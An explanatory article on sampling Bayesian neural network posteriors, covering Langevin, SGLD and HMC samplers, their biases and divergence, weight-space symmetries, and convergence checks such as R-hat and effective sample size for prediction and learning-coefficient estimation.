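# How trustworthy are sampling-based estimates of neural network posteriors and learning coefficients?

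## What is a neural network posterior, and what does it mean to sample it?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it does this. Training usually means searching for one good setting of the weights. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of error, on a small batch of the training data. But a large network has many weight settings that fit the training data about equally well, and these can produce different outputs for new inputs.

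The Bayesian alternative keeps all of these settings and assigns a probability to each. This probability distribution over weights is called the posterior. For all but very small networks, nobody can write the posterior down in a usable form, so researchers draw random weight settings from it, which is called "sampling the posterior". Researchers in Bayesian deep learning average the sampled networks' predictions, hoping for better accuracy and more reliable uncertainty estimates. Some interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, use the samples to measure the shape of the loss around one particular network.

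### Prior, likelihood, posterior, average

Write w for the full list of weights and D for the training data, which consist of n inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The prior p(w) expresses how plausible each weight setting is before anyone looks at the data. Most work uses a Gaussian centred on zero for every weight, which favours small weights. The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training set:

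p(D|w) = p(y₁|x₁, w) × … × p(yₙ|xₙ, w)

Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw

The posterior is closely related to the ordinary training loss. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) defines a posterior energy U(w) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w), so the posterior is proportional to exp(−U(w)). For a classifier, dividing U by the number of training examples, n, gives the usual training loss plus a penalty on the weights. SGD tries to minimize this penalized loss, while a sampler moves through weight space and spends more time where the loss is low.

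To predict the label y of a new input x, a Bayesian averages over every weight setting, in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

This is the Bayesian average. The weights enter both integrals through many layers of nonlinear functions, so neither integral has an algebraic formula. Computing them on a grid is also infeasible. As Betancourt (2017) explains in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, a grid with N values per weight needs N^d evaluations for d weights. Ten values for each of 100 weights would need 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, list recent sampling runs on networks with 11 million to 73 million weights, and one that sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3.

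Samples offer a way round the grid. Given S weight settings w₁, …, w_S from the posterior, the average of their predictions approximates the integral:

p(y|x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y|x, wₛ)

For S independent samples, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√S, whatever the number of weights. But independent samples from the posterior are hard to get. One option is to draw from a convenient approximation to the posterior and reweight the draws to correct for the mismatch. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy Gaussian to show that this scales badly. By its formula, if the approximation gets the variance of each weight wrong by about 10 per cent, the variance of the correction factors is 0.05 for 10 weights, about 150 for 1,000 weights and more than 10²¹ for 10,000. When the variance is that large, a handful of draws dominates the average.

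### Markov chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves in small steps, so it doesn't need a good global guess. A Markov chain is a sequence of random positions in which the next position depends only on the present one. Fearnhead and colleagues illustrate it with a token on the corners of a nine-sided polygon that moves one corner clockwise, moves one corner anticlockwise or stays put, each with probability 1/3. If the token is equally likely to be at any corner now, it is equally likely to be at any corner after the next move. A distribution that the moves leave unchanged is called a stationary distribution of the chain, and here the token's distribution approaches it from any starting corner. If there is a second polygon with no path between the two, the token can never reach it, and any split of the probability between the two polygons is stationary.

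MCMC starts from the distribution we want to sample, π(w), and constructs moves that leave it unchanged. The oldest method is the Metropolis rule. From w, it proposes a random nearby point w′, accepts it with probability min(1, π(w′)/π(w)), and otherwise stays at w and counts it again. The flow of probability from w to w′ is then proportional to π(w) × min(1, π(w′)/π(w)), which equals the smaller of π(w) and π(w′). The flow back is the same size, so π is unchanged. The rule uses only a ratio of densities, so the intractable constant p(D) cancels.

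A chain usually starts at a point that is very improbable under the posterior, so practitioners discard its opening stretch, called burn-in. Fearnhead and colleagues start a chain at 20 when the target is a standard Gaussian, nearly all of whose mass lies between −3 and 3, and judge that about the first 300 positions should be discarded. Mixing is the chain's movement through all parts of the target after burn-in, and it depends heavily on the size of the proposals. In the same example, proposals with a scale of 0.2 are accepted 88 per cent of the time but move the chain slowly. Proposals with a scale of 20 are accepted 6 per cent of the time, so the chain mostly stays where it is. A scale of 2 works well.

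### Langevin dynamics, SGLD and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Random proposals ignore the slope of the landscape, which neural network software computes cheaply. Langevin dynamics uses it. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2) ∇log π(w) + √ε · η

where ε is the step size, ∇log π(w) points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest, and η is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The gradient pulls the weights towards high probability and the noise pushes them off again. In the limit of infinitely small steps the two balance so that π is exactly the stationary distribution.

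Real steps have a finite size, which introduces an error. Suppose the model has one weight and π is a standard Gaussian. Then ∇log π(w) = −w, and each step sends w to (1 − ε/2)w + √ε · η. The variance v that this rule preserves satisfies v = (1 − ε/2)²v + ε, so v = 1/(1 − ε/4). With ε = 0.4, the samples have a variance of 1.11 instead of the target's 1. A Metropolis test after each step would remove the error, but each test requires evaluating the posterior on the whole dataset.

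Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proposed to skip the test and to make the gradient cheap as well. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) takes the step above but estimates the gradient from a batch B of m examples:

∇log π(w) ≈ ∇log p(w) + (n/m) Σ ∇log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w), summing over the examples i in B

Without the added noise, this is just SGD. Using batches also introduces noise, but Welling and Teh argue that it can be ignored as the step size ε shrinks. The deliberate noise has variance ε, while the batch noise has variance proportional to ε², so the deliberate noise dominates as ε falls towards zero. The error from finite steps vanishes too. This argument requires ε to keep shrinking, but the chain mixes more and more slowly as it does. Welling and Teh suggest holding ε constant once it is small enough, which stops mixing from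 slowing further but leaves some bias.

Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) call small-batch methods fundamentally biased because they omit the acceptance test and the batch noise disturbs the stationary distribution. Sommer and Rügamer reply that with small enough steps, this bias is usually smaller than the error from the starting point and from having too few samples. Their claim is about predictions and may not hold for other uses of the samples.

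Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the careful and expensive method. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, who first brought it into statistics in work on neural networks, describes a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. The puck's position is w, the height of the surface is U(w), and the puck has a momentum r with kinetic energy |r|²/2. Each iteration begins by drawing a new random momentum from a Gaussian. The computer then simulates the slide with "leapfrog" steps of size h:

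1. r ← r − (h/2) ∇U(w)
2. w ← w + h r
3. r ← r − (h/2) ∇U(w)

After L such steps, the sampler applies the Metropolis test. The total energy is H = U(w) + |r|²/2. The sampler accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), and otherwise stays at the old position and counts it again. A perfect simulation would conserve H, so the sampler would accept every proposal. In one of Neal's examples, simulation error raises H by 0.41, which gives an acceptance probability of 0.66.

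HMC and Langevin dynamics are closely related. With one leapfrog step (L = 1), HMC moves to w − (h²/2)∇U(w) + h r, which is the Langevin step with ε = h². With a larger L, HMC travels a long way in a consistent direction before its momentum is redrawn, whereas a Langevin chain draws new noise at every step. Each leapfrog step requires a gradient over the full dataset, and Izmailov and colleagues used up to 100,000 leapfrog steps per iteration.

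### Temperature

Physicists write the probability of a state with energy E as proportional to exp(−E/T), with T the temperature, and samplers borrowed the idea along with the vocabulary. The tempered posterior is

p_T(w) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T) = [p(D|w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the Bayesian posterior. Lowering T below 1 sharpens it into a cold posterior. If one setting has energy 2 lower than another, it is about 7 times as probable at T = 1 and nearly 500 million times as probable at T = 0.1. Wenzel and colleagues interpret the sharpening as counting every training example 1/T times and rescaling the prior. At T = 0 only the peak remains. Raising T above 1 flattens the distribution.

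Other authors temper the likelihood alone and leave the prior as it was:

p_β(w) ∝ p(D|w)^β p(w), with inverse temperature β = 1/T

With a Gaussian prior, cooling the whole posterior is equivalent to cooling only the likelihood and changing the prior's variance, as Aitchison (2020) notes in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*. For example, cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.1 with a prior variance of 1 gives the same distribution as raising only the likelihood to the power 10 with a prior variance of 0.1. The distributions sampled in two papers may still differ at the same reported temperature if one tempers the prior and the other does not.

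### Many weight settings, one function

The posterior of a network with two weights has most of the features that make these posteriors unusual. Let f(x) = abx, so the network multiplies its input by one weight and then by the other. This is the smallest deep linear network, a stack of matrices without nonlinearities. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses deep linear networks to test samplers. Weight space is the plane of all pairs (a, b). Function space is the set of functions the network can compute, which here are the straight lines through the origin, each identified by its slope ab. The pairs (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) are far apart in weight space but are the same point in function space.

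Suppose the data come from y = x plus noise. The best pairs (a, b) are then all the points on the curve ab = 1. Moving along this curve changes the weights but not the loss, a property called degeneracy. A one-weight network f(x) = wx computes the same functions but has no degeneracy, because only one value of w is best.

Every point on the curve has the same likelihood, so with a flat prior the posterior density is also the same along it. A sampler still spends more time near some parts of the curve than others, because the band of well-fitting pairs around it varies in width. The band of pairs whose product is within 0.01 of the best value is about 0.014 wide at (1, 1) and about 0.002 wide at (10, 0.1). A stretch of the curve near (1, 1) therefore has about seven times as much probability around it as an equally long stretch near (10, 0.1), although both stretches fit equally well.

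The contrast grows if the true slope is zero. The best pairs then form a cross, made up of all points with a = 0 or b = 0, and all give f(x) = 0. In a square with sides of length 2 around the centre of the cross, the pairs with a slope within 0.01 of zero cover an area of 0.224. In a square of the same size around (3, 0), they cover 0.014. The peak height is the same in both squares, but the first has 16 times the near-perfect area. The probability of a region is density multiplied by volume, summed over the region, so the height of the peak alone can mislead badly.

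When a network has many weights, volume matters even without degeneracy. Betancourt divides the space around a peak into three slices along each axis. The central box is a third of the total in one dimension, a ninth in two and a twenty-seventh in three. For a standard Gaussian over a million weights, almost all samples lie at a distance of about 1,000 from the peak. A good sample from a posterior is therefore not a near-copy of the network with the lowest loss.

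### Covering the posterior and measuring a neighbourhood

The curve ab = 1 has a second branch, through (−1, −1). A chain that moves in small steps from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must cross a = 0 or b = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input and fits the data very poorly. With plenty of data, the chain will in practice never cross, so it misses half of the posterior in weight space. But flipping both signs changes neither the function nor a Gaussian prior, so the two branches carry the same distribution over functions, and a chain that explores one branch properly gives the correct Bayesian average. For this reason, Izmailov and colleagues care mostly about mixing in function space, and they apply R-hat, a check that compares several chains, to predictions as well as to weights. In a real network, separate regions may also contain different functions, and a chain that misses those regions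 will give wrong predictions.

Prediction is thus a global task, since the samples must represent all the functions that the posterior supports, in the right proportions. Measuring geometry is a local task, in which the researcher picks a trained network w*, adds a pull towards it, and records the loss at the points that the sampler visits nearby. Hitchcock and Hoogland use a Gaussian pull, proportional to exp(−γ|w − w*|²/2), where γ sets its strength. They use it to estimate the local learning coefficient, an exponent for how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss goes to zero. The second branch of the curve is irrelevant to this estimate, and a chain that moved onto it would spoil the measurement.

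A method can work well for prediction but poorly for estimating local geometry. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately by SGD. It may reach many distant regions, but it contributes only one point from each, so it provides no information about the volume around any of them. The Langevin chain with ε = 0.4 produces samples that correctly average to zero, so a prediction that depended only on that average would be perfect. But its energy w²/2 averages 0.56 instead of 0.5, so an estimate of local geometry based on the rise in energy around the peak would be 11 per cent too high.

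## Why are these posteriors hard to sample?

The network f(x) = abx has two branches of equally good weights, and a chain that moves in small steps stays on the branch where it started. Larger networks have many more copies of the same solution. Each unit in a hidden layer applies the same nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, so two units can trade all their incoming and outgoing weights without changing the function the network computes. A layer of 50 units has 50! possible orderings, about 3 × 10⁶⁴, and each ordering is a different point in weight space. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of more than 10²⁰⁰ symmetric peaks even for small networks.

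Rescaling adds continuous families of weight settings that compute the same function. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor doesn't change the function. Reordering the units doesn't change the density of a Gaussian prior, but rescaling them can. For f(x) = abx with a prior variance of 1, the prior contributes an energy of (a² + b²)/2, which is 1 at (1, 1) and about 50 at (10, 0.1). Both points give the same function, so the posterior density is about e⁴⁹ times higher at (1, 1).

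### Missing copies and missing solutions

Regions that differ only in the ordering of the units make the same predictions, so exploring one of them properly is enough for the correct Bayesian average, as with the two branches of ab = 1. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, works out the extreme case of a network with no spare units and unlimited data. The posterior then shrinks to one point per ordering. The weights differ between these points, but the predictions have zero variance.

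Missing a distinct solution distorts the averaged prediction. Suppose 60 per cent of the posterior lies around networks that give an image a 0.9 probability of showing a cat, and 40 per cent around networks that give it 0.2. The Bayesian average is 0.62. A chain stuck in the first region yields 0.9, however long it runs. Running one chain in each region and pooling the samples equally yields 0.55, which is closer but still wrong, because neither chain measures how much probability its region holds relative to the other.

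Exact copies do ruin summaries of the weights themselves. In *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2023) drew 1,000 HMC samples of a network with 512 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits, and the samples had a test accuracy of 98.4 per cent. Xiao and colleagues then took the mean and variance of each weight across the samples and drew new networks from the matching Gaussian. The new networks had an accuracy of 11.1 per cent, about as good as guessing. Reordering the units of every sample to match a reference sample before taking the means and variances raised this to 82.3 per cent.

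### Barriers and connections

To reach a distinct solution, a chain has to pass through the weights in between, and it will almost never do so if they fit the data badly. Researchers commonly look for such a barrier by moving in a straight line from one trained network to another and recording how far the loss rises above the average of the two ends. Earlier work that Xiao and colleagues build on found that reordering one network's units to match the other's essentially removes this barrier, which led to the conjecture that the loss has a single basin, apart from reorderings.

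The evidence is better for networks trained by ordinary optimisation than for posterior samples. In the digit experiment, the align-and-average procedure gave 97.7 per cent on a deep ensemble and 82.3 per cent on the HMC samples. Xiao and colleagues suspect the matching algorithm caused the lower figure, but the HMC samples may be less alike than the networks in the ensemble.

Spare units connect permuted copies of a network in a different way. Suppose a network has units A and B, and a spare unit C whose outgoing weights are zero. C's incoming weights can change freely because C has no effect on the next layer. Once they equal A's, A's outgoing weights can be moved gradually to C without changing the total input to the next layer, which leaves A as the spare. Two more rounds swap the roles of A and B, and the network computes the same function throughout. But the path is narrow, because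 C's outgoing weights must stay close to zero while its incoming weights change, within a margin that shrinks as the amount of data grows. A chain may therefore take impractically long to follow it.

Adding more spare units changes the shape of the whole posterior. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with more units than the function requires. In a ReLU network, one unit can split into several, with all the weights of the m-th part equal to the original's times √cₘ, where the numbers cₘ add up to 1. Each part contributes a share cₘ of the original output, so the function stays the same. The sum of squared weights also stays the same, so a Gaussian prior gives every such split the same density. Rügamer shows that even unlimited data would determine only the function, not the split.

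Kobialka and colleagues calculate the effect for a linear network with M hidden units, f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_M b_M)x. Among weights that give the correct slope β, each weight has mean zero and nearly its prior variance, and the covariance of aₘ and bₘ is β/M. The posterior has two separate wings when there is one unit, but with many units a plot of any one pair (aₘ, bₘ) looks almost like the round cloud of the prior.

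Kobialka and colleagues found similar clouds in real networks, using up to 10 million samples from 10,000 chains, and prediction quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains. They conclude that a full characterisation of the posterior is practically possible. That is a strong conclusion to draw from pooled samples, because thousands of chains that each stay in one place can together fill a smooth cloud, and they consider a single chain unlikely to move between different assignments of units to roles. The levelling-off is encouraging for prediction, but it gives no information about regions that no chain entered.

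Connectedness also varies within a network. When Sommer and colleagues ran ten chains on a seven-layer network, the chains occupied separate regions in the first layer's weights, overlapped in the deeper layers, and became more concentrated again in the last. They conjecture that the inputs and outputs constrain the roles of nearby units, while units in the middle can exchange roles more easily. They also note that connectedness depends on the sampler, since one sampler may cross a low-probability region that another cannot.

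Many sampling chains on ReLU networks got stuck almost immediately and predicted worse than a linear model, and the problem was worse in larger networks. Starting the chains from trained networks solved it, so much of the trouble apparently came from bad starting points, where many ReLU units output zero and provide no gradient.

### Steep and flat directions

A single connected region can still be slow to explore. Take f(x) = abx at the point (a, b) = (1, 1), with n examples, a noise variance of 1 and inputs whose squares average 1. The energy's curvature across the curve ab = 1 is about 2n, because every example adds to it. Along the curve, only the prior contributes curvature. With 5,000 examples, the two curvatures are about 10,000 and roughly 1.

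In a direction with curvature k, the gradient part of a Langevin step multiplies the distance from the peak by 1 − εk/2. If ε is above 4/k, the chain overshoots the peak by more at each step. This limits ε to 0.0004 in the steep direction, and keeping the error in the variance to 11 per cent requires εk = 0.4, or ε = 0.00004. Each step then removes only 1/50,000 of the distance from the peak in the flat direction, so the chain takes about 50,000 steps to lose most of the starting point's influence. More data increase the contrast between the steep and flat directions.

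HMC works better because it keeps moving in one direction. In this example, about 150 leapfrog steps of size 0.01 would carry it across the flat direction, though each step needs a gradient over the full dataset. Preconditioning, which gives each weight its own step size, takes less computation. It helps when the loss is steep along some weights and flat along others, but not at (1, 1), where the steep direction is a + b, the flat one is a − b, and both weights get the same step size.

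Preconditioning can also introduce a new bias. If the step sizes change as the chain moves, the sampler needs a correction term to keep the posterior stationary. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, follow the usual practice of omitting this term because it requires too much computation for a large network.

### The biases of SGLD

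SGLD has the finite-step error of any Langevin method, adds noise from its batches, and has no accept-or-reject test to correct either. The one-weight Gaussian posterior shows how the first two compare. If the batch noise in the gradient has variance s², the chain's stationary variance becomes

v = (1 + εs²/4) / (1 − ε/4)

instead of 1. The denominator is the finite-step error and the numerator is the effect of the batches. For a correctly specified model, s² is about n/m, the size of the dataset divided by the size of a batch. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, s² is 500. A step size of 0.4, which gave a variance of 1.11 with exact gradients, now gives 57. To bring the batch error down to 10 per cent, ε has to fall to 0.0008.

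Batch noise is also stronger in some directions than in others. To measure the effect, Sommer, Diao and colleagues added artificial noise to the gradients of ten-dimensional test distributions with known answers. Their error score is the squared error in the average of w², divided by the variance of w². On a badly scaled Gaussian, SGLD scored 0.03 when the noise was equal in all directions, 0.18 when it differed between coordinates and 0.33 when it changed from place to place. The last score means that the average squared weight was wrong by roughly 80 per cent. On a funnel-shaped distribution, however, noise that differed between coordinates did less harm than equal noise. These tests show that uneven noise can bias SGLD, but they don't measure how large the bias is in a real network.

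One remedy is to rescale the weights until the noise is equal in all directions. When the noise differed between coordinates, rescaling cut the score of Sommer, Diao and colleagues' own sampler from 0.245 to 0.038 on the same badly scaled Gaussian. For large networks, they can feasibly estimate only the noise in each weight, not the correlations between weights. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) also tries to control the batch noise, which it models as Gaussian.

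Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, argue that omitting the Metropolis test often isn't a serious problem. They divide a sampler's error into three parts: the lingering effect of the starting point, the discretisation error from finite steps, and the random error from having finitely many samples. The test removes the discretisation error, but the energy error it penalises grows with the number of weights, so a larger network needs smaller steps to keep the same acceptance rate. The chain then moves more slowly, which makes the other two errors worse. Without the test, a modest reduction in step size can make the discretisation error negligible compared with the other two. In the one-weight example, for instance, the random error in the variance estimated from 100 independent samples is about 14 per cent, more than the 11 per cent bias at ε = 0.4.

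Experiments outside neural networks support the same conclusion. In *Practical and Scalable Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Without the Metropolis Test*, Robnik, Cohn-Gordon and Seljak (2024) chose step sizes to meet a set tolerance for bias. Their samplers consistently outperformed versions that used the Metropolis test, including on physics models with over a million parameters. *Fast Accurate Quantum Monte Carlo without Metropolis Adjustment* (2026) reports a similar advantage on quantum systems and notes that samplers with and without the test are both exact only in limits that no real run reaches.

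Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Delocalization of bias in unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and underdamped Langevin* that the number of steps needed to control the bias in any K variables grows like √K and depends only logarithmically on the total number of variables. The proof requires the variables to interact weakly or sparsely, and weights that multiply each other, like a and b, may well violate that condition.

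The case for skipping the test is convincing for predictions made with full-data gradients, as in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*. It is weaker for SGLD, where batch noise can require far smaller steps than discretisation does. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) lists approximate prediction with Bayesian neural networks among the sensible uses of samplers without the test. For work that needs the exact posterior, *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a Langevin sampler with the test, which takes more computation but has no systematic error from the step size.

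### When the Langevin step explodes

The errors above are finite, but a Langevin chain can also run off to infinity. Take one weight with energy U(w) = w⁴. The gradient of the log density is −4w³, so each step sends w to

w − 2εw³ + √ε · η = (1 − 2εw²)w + √ε · η

When w is near zero, the factor 1 − 2εw² is slightly below 1, so each step shrinks the weight a little. Once w² exceeds 1/ε, the factor is below −1, so the weight changes sign and grows. With ε = 0.01, this happens when |w| exceeds 10. Ignoring the noise, a chain at 11 moves to −15.6, 61, −4,390, and then 1.7 billion. A Metropolis test would reject the first of these moves because the energy rises from about 14,600 to 59,500.

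How much this matters depends on the step size ε. At the threshold, the target density is e^(−1/ε²) times its peak value. For ε = 0.01 that is e^(−10,000), so a chain that starts near zero will never reach the threshold in practice. For ε = 0.5 the threshold is 1.4 and the density there is 2 per cent of the peak, so the chain will soon reach it and diverge.

Hitchcock and Hoogland recount that Roberts and Tweedie proved in 1996 that the Langevin step without a Metropolis test fails to converge for a class of distributions of this kind, whose log densities are polynomials with degenerate critical points. Smaller steps do not fully fix the problem. In *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009) divided a fixed span of simulated time into more and more steps. In their main example, the pull towards zero is −w³, the same as for w⁴ up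 to a constant. They proved that the expected size of the simulated weight goes to infinity as the steps get smaller, although the true expected size is finite. The chance of crossing the threshold becomes exponentially small, but the weight then grows so large that these rare runs still dominate the expectation.

This theorem is narrower than Hitchcock and Hoogland's summary of it as divergence whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. It covers only one-dimensional processes, and in the Langevin case the gradient must grow at least as fast as |w| raised to some power greater than 1, so growth like w log|w| is too slow for the proof. The theorem also concerns an expectation, which extreme values can dominate even if they are too rare to appear in any actual run.

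A companion paper, *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients* (Hutzenthaler and Jentzen, 2009), proves that averages over N² runs of N steps each do converge to the right answer, with probability one, for a large class of one-dimensional equations, including the −w³ example. In its simulation of that example, the average of w² was 0.517 with 2 steps and 0.454 with 512, against a reference value of 0.453. This is reassuring for short runs, but a chain that runs forever with a fixed step size has a positive probability of exploding, as Mattingly, Stuart and Higham showed in 2002.

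An explosion is easy to notice, but estimates can also be wrong without exploding. Hutzenthaler and colleagues also simulated an equation whose noise grows with the weight. At one noise level, five of ten estimates overflowed. The other five looked normal, at 0.51 to 0.55, but the true value was 1.54.

### The gap in convergence theory

Most theorems that guarantee convergence exclude such cases by assumption. The usual condition is that the gradient is globally Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant α,

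|∇log π(w₁) − ∇log π(w₂)| ≤ α|w₁ − w₂| for all w₁ and w₂

This condition prevents the gradient from growing faster than linearly. *The Performance Of The Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm Without Smoothness Assumptions* (2025) finds it throughout the literature. Some results on SGLD instead require a function V, with bounded second derivatives, such that |∇V|² + |∇log π|² is at most a constant times V. Such a V grows at most quadratically, so ∇log π again grows at most linearly.

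Deep linear networks with two or more layers violate both conditions. An N-layer network multiplies its input by N weight matrices, so its output is a polynomial of degree N in the weights. Squaring the error doubles the degree, so the loss has degree 2N, as Hitchcock and Hoogland prove, and its gradient has degree 2N − 1. The theorems apply to one layer, where the gradient is linear, but with two layers the gradient is already cubic. For example, if f(x) = abx with a = b = w and the true slope is 1, the loss is proportional to (w² − 1)², which behaves like w⁴ far from zero. A Gaussian prior, or a Gaussian pull towards a trained network, only adds a linear term to the gradient, which can't cancel the cubic one.

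One repair is to shrink the gradient where it is large, so that it grows at most linearly, as "tamed" algorithms such as *kTULA* (2025) do. In the w⁴ example, dividing the pull 2εw³ by 1 + 2εw² means that a noiseless step takes w to w/(1 + 2εw²), which is closer to zero however large w is. *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026) presents taming as an alternative to gradient clipping, the standard defence against exploding gradients in deep learning. *Tamed Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2026) extends taming to samplers with momentum and batches.

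The explosions come from how the loss grows far from the solution, not from degeneracy. The energy √(1 + w⁴) is as flat at its minimum as w⁴, but its gradient grows only linearly far away, so it satisfies the Lipschitz condition. A chain that stays close to a trained network may therefore measure a degenerate neighbourhood well, even when the global theorems do not apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider why such local measurements succeed an open theoretical problem, and rely instead on tests against deep linear networks whose true learning coefficients are known.

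## How can anyone tell whether a sampler has converged?

A chain that has stayed in one region of the posterior is hard to detect, because its samples look as stable as those of a chain that has explored the whole posterior. Researchers cannot compare the samples with the posterior itself, so they usually run several chains and compare them with each other.

### R-hat

The standard comparison is R-hat. A researcher starts M chains in different places, draws N samples from each and chooses a number to monitor, such as one weight or one prediction. Let W be the variance of that number within a chain, averaged over the chains, and let V be the variance of the M chain averages. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give a formula equivalent to

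R̂ = √( [ W · (N − 1)/N + V ] / W )

The numerator of R̂ estimates the variance of all the samples together, and the denominator is the variance within the separate chains. Chains that sample the same distribution have nearly equal averages, so V, the variance of those averages, is close to 0 and R̂ is close to 1. If two long chains have averages of −1 and +1 and each has a variance of 0.01, the overall average is 0, so V = (1 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 2 and R̂ ≈ √(2.01/0.01) ≈ 14.

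Researchers long accepted R-hat values up to 1.1, which lets the averages of two long chains differ by up to 0.65 within-chain standard deviations. Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and using a limit of 1.01, which would let the averages of two long chains differ by up to 0.2 standard deviations. They found that R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before convergence. This can happen when the early steps pull all the chains towards the centre of the distribution and later steps spread them out again.

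Because the formula compares averages, it misses some obvious failures. If one chain drifts steadily from 0 to 1 while another drifts from 1 to 0, both average 0.5 and R-hat is 1, although neither has settled. The usual remedy cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which raises R-hat to 2.2 here. Chains with the same average but different spreads can also have an R-hat near 1. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains, one with a third of the variance of the others, and R-hat stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Their improved version also compares how far each chain's samples lie from the pooled median, which detects the difference in spread. It uses ranks instead of raw values so that a few extreme samples can't hide a shift, though they don't consider it foolproof either.

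### False alarms and false reassurance

For neural networks, R-hat can mislead in both directions. The network f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) computes |x| when (w₁, w₂) is (1, −1), and also when it is (−1, 1), because swapping the two units doesn't change the function. Suppose one chain stays near (1, −1) and another near (−1, 1), with a variance of 0.01 in each weight. R-hat for w₁ is then 14, as calculated above. This is a false alarm. The two chains' predictions have the same distribution for every input, so R-hat for the predictions is 1.

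False reassurance is more dangerous. If every chain in the earlier cat-image example ends up in the larger of the two regions, R-hat is 1, even though the chains all give a prediction of 0.9 and the Bayesian average is 0.62. Extra chains help only if at least one starts at a point that leads to the smaller region. If 5 per cent of starting points do, four chains will all miss that region 81 per cent of the time, and ten chains will all miss it 60 per cent of the time.

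Chains can also cover the right regions and still converge to the wrong distribution. The Langevin chain with ε = 0.4 settles at a variance of 1.11 instead of 1, wherever it starts. Every chain has the same bias, so R-hat still goes to 1. A high R-hat therefore shows that the chains haven't all converged to one distribution, but a low R-hat can't establish that they have, or that the distribution is the right one.

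### Trace plots and effective sample size

A trace plot shows the monitored number against the step number. It makes drift easy to see, and plotting several chains together shows whether they occupy the same range. A flat trace from a single chain is weak evidence of convergence, since a chain stuck in one region also produces one. Vehtari and colleagues prefer rank plots. To make one, a researcher ranks the pooled samples from all chains and draws a histogram of each chain's ranks. If the chains sample the same distribution, every histogram is roughly flat. With millions of weights, there are too many plots of either kind for anyone to inspect.

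Even a chain that reaches everywhere may do so slowly, and neighbouring samples then carry much the same information. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent samples that would estimate an average equally well:

ESS = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Here ρₜ is the correlation between samples t steps apart. In the steep-and-flat example of the previous section, each step removed 1/50,000 of the distance from the peak in the flat direction. The correlation therefore shrinks by that fraction per step, and the ESS is about N/100,000, so a million steps are equivalent to about ten independent samples. The random error of an estimated average is the posterior standard deviation divided by √ESS, which is about 32 per cent of the standard deviation when the ESS is 10. Vehtari and colleagues recommend an ESS above 400, which keeps the error below 5 per cent.

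An ESS computed from one chain can be far too high, because it doesn't account for regions the chain never visited. Vehtari and colleagues' version also uses the differences between chains, so when chains are stuck in separate regions, it falls to roughly the number of regions found, however many samples each chain draws. For the two chains near (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the ESS for w₁ would be about 2.

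Each quantity has its own effective sample size (ESS). In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer and colleagues found low ESS for the weights even in networks that predicted well, and they doubt that ESS is a good measure of convergence for such models. Low ESS for the weights still makes summaries of the weights less reliable, but if only the predictions matter, the relevant figure is the ESS of the predictions.

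### Weights or predictions?

In the 2021 HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues, the chains agreed much better on predictions than on weights. Users of the statistics software Stan debated this result in a forum thread, *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*. Some were surprised that the weights had not looked far worse, given the number of relabelled copies. One participant suggested that many weights might do nothing. The data don't constrain such a weight, so it follows the prior in every chain and passes the convergence check. Xiao and colleagues found many such weights in their HMC samples of a digit classifier, with a spread close to the prior's.

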